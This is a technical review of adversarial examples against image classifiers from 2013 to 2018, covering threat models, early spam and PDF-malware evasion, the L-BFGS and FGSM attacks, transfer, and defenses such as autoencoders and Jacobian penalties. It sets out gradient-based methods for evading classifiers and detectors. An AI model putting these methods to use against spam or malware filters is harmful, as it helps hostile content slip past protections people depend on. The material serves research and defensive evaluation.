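# Defenses against adversarial examples from 2013 to 2018 and the attacks that prompted and broke them

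## What adversarial examples are and how a defense is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are photographs. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) reproduces one in which a small, carefully computed change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues reported this behavior in deep neural networks at the end of 2013. Over the next five years, researchers proposed dozens of defenses for image classifiers, and attacks designed for those specific defenses broke most of them, often within months. Disputes over these defenses depend on a few definitions: what a classifier computes, how large a change still counts as slight, what the attacker knows, and how far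 to trust a measured result.

### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a color image has three numbers per pixel. Researchers usually divide these values by 255, so that each number in the input x is between 0 and 1. The network passes x through its layers and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the logits as Z(x). The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

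The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With the three probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers (often millions of them) that determine which function it computes, while the images stay fixed. The weight gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest. Any software that can train a network can compute it. Goodfellow and Papernot illustrate the basic attack with a picture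 of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction in pixel space that makes "cat" more probable and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

### How large a change counts as slight

An attacker who swaps the panda for a photograph of a gibbon has shown nothing, so the definition needs a limit on the change. The usual limit is a distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. Most of the literature uses one of three:

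- L0, the number of pixels that differ;
- L2, the Euclidean length of the difference;
- L∞ ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel value.

If the four pixels of an image change by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the L∞ distance is 0.04. An L0 limit permits large changes to a few pixels, while an L∞ limit permits small changes to all of them.

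The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the limit. A common budget for color images is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, in L∞. This lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the original 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

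None of these norms matches human judgments of similarity perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a different reason for using one. The experimenter has to know the correct label of an altered image without paying a person to look at it, and if the change is small enough, the original label still applies. Goodfellow preferred L∞ for images and used handwritten digits as an example. A 4 and a 9 in the dataset can be only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a digit by 4.8 without changing which digit it is. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow some 4s to be turned into 9s. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart (excluding 1s, many of which look like 7s), so a budget can allow the noise without allowing one digit to be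 turned into another.

Goodfellow also called this setup a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most practical security problems. He preferred a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a clean one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. They argue that the setup is still at least a necessary test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

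### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs the system to mistake them for a person with access, not just for another stranger. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a successful one is the stronger result for an attacker, and resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender.

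Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker either sees only the model's outputs or works on a different model. The second method relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even one of a different type. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it, and send the resulting examples to the real target. The 2025 taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST, still has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer.

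A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false (an attacker with no limits always wins). An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. For example, if a defense is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with a larger L2 change may reveal a practical weakness, but it does not disprove the claim.

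Researchers borrowed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works and to keep secret only something the owner can easily replace, such as a key. If a defense adds fresh random noise to each input, for example, the noise values may stay secret, but the designer has to assume that the attacker knows the distribution they are drawn from. An attack designed with knowledge of the specific defense is called an adaptive attack.

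The difficulty of defending a model depends on who commits first. Goodfellow observed that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender commits first and the attacker may respond, the problem becomes extremely difficult. The white-box setting implies this second order.

### Robust accuracy and the three test sets

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Behind it stands an ideal quantity, which Carlini and colleagues write in terms of the loss L of a model f:

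$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

For each image x with correct label y, one finds the altered image within distance ε that has the highest loss, then averages these losses over images. The averaging is easy, but finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible for a large network. An attack finds an altered image x′ whose loss is high but may be far below the maximum. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A better attack may lower that bound, but only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound.

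Nearly all the experiments use one of three collections of labeled images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains color images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related.

Results on one dataset do not carry over to another, so a defense with 50% robust accuracy on ImageNet cannot be ranked against one with 90% on MNIST using those numbers. The tasks differ in difficulty even without an attack. The undefended networks used in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST images, 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 78% of ImageNet images, while random guessing scores 10% on the first two and 0.1% on the third. The perturbation budgets also differ, since a change of 0.3 per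 pixel leaves a bold digit legible but would hide much of the detail in a photograph. So do the criteria for a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but targeted ones on ImageNet, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly counts as a failure.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

A claim of robustness covers every image within the budget. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit may move by only one level up or down, there can be as many as 3^784 candidates, a number with 375 digits. One misclassified image among them shows that the model is not robust at that input, and a method that finds such images for most of the test set refutes the defense. If a search finds no misclassified image, a different search might still succeed. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance in work between a defender, who must show that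 no attack succeeds, and an attacker, who needs only one that does.

Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker can find one directly by following the input gradient.

Attacks can also fail on a model that isn't robust. Goodfellow and Papernot give the hypothetical example of a classifier that is changed to output only the winning label instead of probabilities. A tiny change to the image now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and any attack that follows it stalls. Yet the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. An attacker can train a similar model that outputs probabilities, find adversarial examples for it, and transfer them to the original. Researchers call it gradient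 masking when a model's gradients misdirect or stall an attack but its adversarial examples remain.

Researchers who try harder to break their own defense test it better, but they can still miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tested them with attacks meant to be adaptive.

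### Evasion before deep learning

Much of this had happened with spam filters a decade earlier. A typical filter of the early 2000s, naive Bayes, gave each word a weight according to how much more often it occurred in spam than in legitimate mail, added up the weights, and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game and computed the changes that would bring a spam message under the threshold with the least effort. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when they were unaltered and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to twenty well-chosen words to each.

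Dalvi and colleagues also built a defense, a filter that anticipated the spammer's best attack, and it missed only 93 spam messages. But the spammer in that experiment was still trying to evade the old filter, so by later standards the attack was not adaptive. When the researchers let both sides keep responding, in the version where the spammer added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that had stopped working for the spammer in one round became useful again after the next.

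Their spammer also knew every weight in the filter, which real spammers did not. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption and studied how an attacker could reconstruct enough of a filter to defeat it. A companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), attacked two filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labeled. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the most suitable word list for each filter, adding 150 or fewer words got half of the blocked spam through, without any access to the filter. If the attacker could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough. This second method would now be called a black-box attack with queries. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming,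 2006) described a cruder version from 2004, which needed 10,000 messages to a single user to find a few words that worked. The user could stop it by turning off remote images.

These filters were linear, so each word changed the total by a fixed amount, whatever else the message contained. Many in the field suspected that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files with an attack suited to linear models. The result seemed to support the suspicion: the attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity (recounted in *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli, 2017). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced an attack for nonlinear models that follows the gradient.

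The method resembles the one image researchers later used. Let g(x) be the detector's score, positive for "malicious". Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for the x that minimizes g(x) within a distance d_max of x⁰. Each iteration takes a short step down the gradient and, if the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, projects it back to the edge of the permitted region. The features were counts of keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, since deleting them tends to corrupt a PDF.

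Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of detector, each set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a flat boundary. A nonlinear support vector machine took somewhat more. Neural networks looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the descent stopped after a few steps or never began. When the researchers added a second term that pulled each file toward the typical features of harmless ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often. The apparent robustness was partly a failure of the search, a pattern that was named gradient masking several years later. The attack also worked nearly as well when the attacker knew only the type of model and trained a substitute on 100 files.

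In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli object to dating adversarial machine learning from the deep-learning papers. They write that the start date "is not 2014" and put it at 2004, with the work on spam. They add that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered known results, including attacks through substitute models and iterative attacks with projected gradients. Biggio is claiming priority partly for his own 2013 paper, and *Wild Patterns* overstates one detail of that work. It credits the paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear models, but the paper's digit demonstration, in which a 3 was altered to pass for a 7, used a linear model.

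Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write Szegedy's paper, began a 2017 timeline in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* with Dalvi and colleagues. In 2018 Goodfellow described the Biggio and Szegedy results as concurrent, saying that Biggio's was published first but that an e-mail from 2012 already mentioned Szegedy's. Biggio's group was trying to get malicious files past a detector, while Szegedy's was trying to find out what deep networks had learned to recognize.

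## The discovery in deep networks and the first defenses, 2013 to 2014

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported two findings about deep networks. Individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units, and a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify practically any image. The second finding contradicted the common assumption that a network accurate on new photographs will also give two nearly identical photographs the same label. ICLR (2024), a machine-learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defenses.

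### The smallest change that yields a chosen label

Suppose an attacker has an image x with m pixel values and wants the network to output a particular wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that achieves this:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here f gives the network's label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. Since a label alone gives an optimizer no gradient to follow, they replaced the condition on it with a term in the quantity to minimize:

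$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability, and a larger constant c penalizes changes to the image more. If c is very large, the best r is close to zero and the label stays correct. If c is very small, the image gets the label l but changes more than it needs to. The smallest successful change therefore comes from roughly the largest c that still produces l. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c, which would be right if the constant multiplied the loss. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, did multiply the loss by the constant, and they described the search in detail. They start with a tiny constant and double it until the attack succeeds. Then they repeatedly halve the interval between the largest constant known to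 fail and the smallest known to work.

For each value of c, an optimizer called L-BFGS minimizes the function. It uses its most recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent, and the box-constrained version keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. Tabacof and Valle point out that such methods are practical here because the attacker adjusts only the pixels, 784 for an MNIST digit, while training may have to adjust hundreds of millions of weights. The procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the search can settle on a larger change than necessary.

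Szegedy and colleagues' attack worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. One was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They show randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, next to altered copies that it labeled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, or about 1.7 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n).

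### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such finely tuned changes depend on how a single network happened to be trained. They made adversarial examples for six MNIST models and tested each model on the examples made for the others. Three models were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each. The sixth classified features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The table gives the error rates of the three nonlinear models, which made almost no mistakes on the unaltered images.

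| Images altered for | Average distortion | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder-based model | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
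| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

The linear models' error rates are harder to interpret. The model with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the clean images, so this result shows no transfer.

Adversarial examples transferred between the nonlinear models, but not reliably, and transfer mostly increased with the size of the change. Size alone can't explain this, because Gaussian noise (an independent random change to each pixel) with a standard deviation of 0.3 did less damage than most of the adversarial changes did at a third of that size or less. Even with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

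A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained two networks with different architectures on one half, and trained a third on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of clean test images. Examples made for the first network fooled the second, which had the same training data, 26.2% of the time, but fooled the third only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged each change to a distortion of 0.1 without altering its direction, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused less than 3% error. A minimal adversarial example lies just across the first network's decision boundary, so an attacker targeting an unseen model has good reason to make a larger change.

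Researchers still disagree about why transfer happens. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tabacof and Valle tested how isolated these examples are by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to move an image completely out of the misclassified region. Regions that large can overlap between two networks even if their boundaries differ slightly.

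Other explanations start from what the models learn. Goodfellow illustrated the simplest case with two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. They ended up with similar weights, so similar changes would fool both. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, and that separately trained networks learn the same ones. A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to interference between features, whose directions overlap because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In small synthetic models, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became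 more alike. Gorton and Lewis (2025) favor the same kind of account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, but concede that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

### The first countermeasures

Image classifiers were already being trained on randomly deformed copies of their training images. Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient, because the deformations come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the network currently gets wrong. They instead mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the original training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with newly generated ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units trained this way had an MNIST test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout,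 which switches off random units during training.

The error fell only when they also generated adversarial versions of each layer's output and used them to train all the layers above, a detail they called "subtle, but essential". Adversarial versions of the higher layers' outputs seemed to help more than those of the input image.

These percentages are error rates on ordinary test images. MNIST has 10,000 of them, so the gain over weight decay is about 40 fewer mistakes. That is evidence of better generalization, but Szegedy and colleagues reported no attack on the retrained network, and its adversarial examples may have been as common and as close to the original images as before. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested in reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), that the training might merely move the adversarial examples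 around. Shalizi also wanted someone to try the attack on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had evaded such classifiers the year before, in work that Szegedy and colleagues don't cite.

The method was also slow, since every new example required its own L-BFGS search during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy considered it impractical for this reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, a much faster one-step attack. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) returned to the idea of perturbing the inner layers and reduces computation by reusing gradients from the previous batch of images.

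Szegedy and colleagues also sketched a second remedy, which they didn't test. A layer φₖ can stretch a change in its input by at most some factor Lₖ:

$$\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k\|r\|$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero, the matrix's largest singular value is the maximum factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the factors for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. In AlexNet the factors ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product over all eight layers is about 790,000, leaving aside the normalization steps. A bound this large rules out almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. A small enough bound would guarantee that there are none within a given distance of an input, so the researchers proposed penalizing large factors during training.

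### Cleaning the input, and attacking the cleaner

A year later, Gu and Rigazio of Panasonic's Silicon Valley laboratory tested several defenses on MNIST in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). They assumed that some change to an input will always fool a classifier, so they aimed to make the smallest such change larger.

They used Szegedy's attack with a shortcut. Instead of searching for the best c for every image, they chose one value per network, the one that fooled it on more than 99% of images with the least total change. A shared constant can't suit every image, so their average distortions probably overstate the true minimum. (Their printed formula for distortion also lacks Szegedy's square root. Their numbers are of a similar size to his, which suggests a misprint.)

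If adversarial examples occupied only tiny regions of the input space, a little random noise should move them out. Gu and Rigazio added Gaussian noise of 0.1 to the input and hidden layers of a convolutional network, averaged 20 runs, and recovered the correct label for just over 35% of the adversarial examples. Blurring the images with a kernel 11 pixels wide worked better. It reduced the network's error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%. Gu and Rigazio inferred that the misclassified regions are fairly large, as Tabacof and Valle later found too, and that adversarial changes consist mostly of fine, pixel-to-pixel variation.

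Next they trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits and to leave clean digits alone. Placed in front of the classifier, it removed at least 90% of the adversarial errors, even when the examples came from a different network than its training examples did. An autoencoder trained on the convolutional network's own adversarial examples cut that network's error on such examples from 100% to 2.6%. A second kind of autoencoder, trained only to remove Gaussian noise, reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%, depending on the classifier.

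The autoencoder looked like a nearly complete defense until Gu and Rigazio attacked it and the classifier together. Fooling the convolutional network then took an average distortion of only 0.038, compared with 0.095 without the autoencoder. The three other networks they tested were also easier to fool with the autoencoder than without it.

The attack required no new technique. Call the autoencoder a and the classifier f. An image x now passes through both, and the output is f(a(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels is

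$$\nabla_x L\big(f(a(x)),l\big) = J_a(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),l\big)\Big|_{z=a(x)}$$

J_a(x) is the autoencoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each of its outputs changes with each input pixel. The autoencoder is a trained network, so this expression is as easy to compute as any other input gradient. The autoencoder had learned to undo changes computed for f alone. An attacker who knows about it can instead target the combined network f(a(x)), which is deeper and has adversarial examples of its own. The same reasoning applies to any differentiable component in front of a classifier, including many of the input cleaners that other researchers proposed between 2016 and 2018.

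The chain rule explains why the attack remains possible, but not why it became easier. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned its task without any information about the classifier's. A small change r to the image reaches the classifier as approximately J_a(x)r, where J_a(x) is the autoencoder's Jacobian at x. If the autoencoder amplifies changes in some direction by a factor of 2.5, a distortion of 0.038 in that direction becomes 0.095 at the classifier.

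### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio concluded that the insensitivity to small changes had to come from training the whole network for it. They took the method from the contractive autoencoder, whose training penalizes the Jacobian of its hidden layer. For a classifier with output y and correct answer t, the quantity to minimize would be

$$\sum_i \left( L(t^{(i)},y^{(i)}) + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial y^{(i)}}{\partial x^{(i)}} \right\|_F \right)$$

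The second term is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For MNIST, the Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. If all of them are small at a training image, a slight change to that image barely changes the outputs. The constant λ sets the balance between keeping the entries small and classifying accurately.

They considered this penalty too expensive to compute, so the network they actually trained, the Deep Contractive Network, has a separate penalty for each layer:

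$$\sum_{j=1}^{H+1} \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|_F$$

Here h₀ is the image, h₁ to h_H are the outputs of the hidden layers, and the last h is the network's output. The full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so making every factor small makes the product small. But the product can also be small when some factors are large, for example if one layer stretches a direction that the next layer maps to zero. The layer-wise penalty also discourages this harmless stretching, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what the network can learn.

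The table gives the average distortion their attack needed, with the error on clean test images in brackets.

| Network | No defense | With autoencoder | Deep Contractive Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 (1.8%) | 0.049 (2.1%) | 0.107 (2.3%) |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 (1.6%) | 0.051 (1.9%) | 0.102 (2.0%) |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 (2.0%) | 0.043 (2.1%) | 0.106 (2.0%) |
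| Convolutional | 0.095 (0.9%) | 0.038 (1.1%) | 0.106 (1.2%) |

The attack still succeeded on 100% of the images, but it had no limit on perturbation size and could make each change as large as necessary. The defense is therefore better judged by how large the changes had to be. Their size grew by only 12% for the convolutional network and by 27% in the best case. The convolutional network also made a third more errors on clean images. Gu and Rigazio didn't report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit, so their results can't show how many images the penalty would protect from an attacker with such a limit.

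Training with Gaussian noise achieved much of the same gain more simply. When they added noise to the input and every hidden layer of the network with 200-unit layers, the distortion needed to fool it rose to 0.099, compared with 0.102 with the penalty, and the clean error was 2.0% in both cases. The two methods are related because, as they note, training with noise on the input becomes equivalent to the full Jacobian penalty as the noise shrinks toward zero.

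Carlini and Wagner later put the Deep Contractive Network among the early defenses that failed or brought only marginal gains. In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Akhtar and Mian call its robustness to L-BFGS attacks reasonable but add that many stronger attacks had appeared since.

The full penalty later became practical. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated it by differentiating a random combination of the outputs once, instead of differentiating every output separately. On MNIST, training with this estimate took only about 1.3 times as much computation, and the average norm of the Jacobian fell from 32.9 to 1.1 with no loss of clean accuracy. The network also resisted many-step gradient attacks better than one trained on adversarial examples. That comparison favored the penalty,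 however, because the adversarial training used changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while one of the attacks allowed about 0.125. Layer-wise penalties are still used for other purposes. *DREG* (2026), for example, penalizes a closely related quantity in each layer as a general aid to training.

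## Training on one-step attacks, 2014 to 2017

Training on adversarial examples requires a constant supply of new ones, and the L-BFGS attack was too slow to provide them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (December 2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced an attack that needs only one gradient. They derived the attack from a theory of why adversarial examples exist.

### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

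Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Consider a model that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score becomes

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight, so the change is η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

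A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a gibbon, this shift raises the probability from 1% to 99.7%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.007 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.027, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or 388. The attack that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon also used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds on that network's input scale to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

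Deep networks are not linear, but many are made of linear pieces because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore approximated the loss J near an image by its tangent plane:

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(x)$$

This is the same problem as before, with the input gradient in place of the weights, and it has the same solution:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

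For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds exactly the most damaging change allowed by the budget ε. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. With the same budget, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

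The theory suggests that separately trained networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, they should give a transferred example the same wrong label. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear, did so 54.3% of the time.

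Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. Their algorithm follows a straight line between two images and finds every point at which a network passes from one linear piece to the next. The lines between images and their FGSM versions crossed many pieces, whereas under the strict form of the linear explanation both images would lie in the same piece. For an ordinary MNIST network, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. Because neighboring pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, they also compared the gradients. Along the way to the adversarial example, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

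This means the tangent plane is not an accurate approximation of the network at that distance. FGSM can still work, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, if enough of those signs remain useful. A second result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Networks trained to resist attacks had as few as a fifth as many linear pieces over the same distance as ordinary ones, but if excess linearity causes vulnerability, a network should become less linear as it becomes robust.

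### Training on FGSM examples

The attack was useful for training whether or not the theory behind it was right. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they computed afresh from the current weights θ:

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \alpha J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

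They set α to 0.5, their first guess, in all their experiments. In logistic regression, one can write out the effect exactly. With labels y of 1 or −1, the loss on the worst-case input is

$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack reduces the model's margin of safety by ε‖w‖₁. An ordinary penalty on the weights adds the same cost however confident the model is, but here the cost nearly vanishes once the margin is large. This made a practical difference. Maxout networks trained well with ε = 0.25, while a penalty on the first layer's absolute weights with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left them with more than 5% error on their own training data.

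For the main MNIST experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the maxout network to 1,600 units per layer. Adversarial training reduced its error on clean test digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs, and its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Training on random noise was no substitute for training on adversarial examples. A network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Random noise does not tend to line up with the gradient, so most of the noisy images were no harder for the network than the clean ones.

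All of these tests used FGSM as the attack, so they measured resistance to the method the network had trained on.

### Many small steps instead of one

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and trusts it for the whole distance ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the researchers recomputed it along the way. Their basic iterative method starts with X₀ = X and repeats a small FGSM step:

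$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N,y))\big\}$$

After each step, the clipping function moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. They set α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For a budget of 16 levels, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach its limit. Biggio's 2013 evasion attack had also alternated gradient steps with a return to the permitted region, as does PGD, which became the standard attack for testing later defenses.

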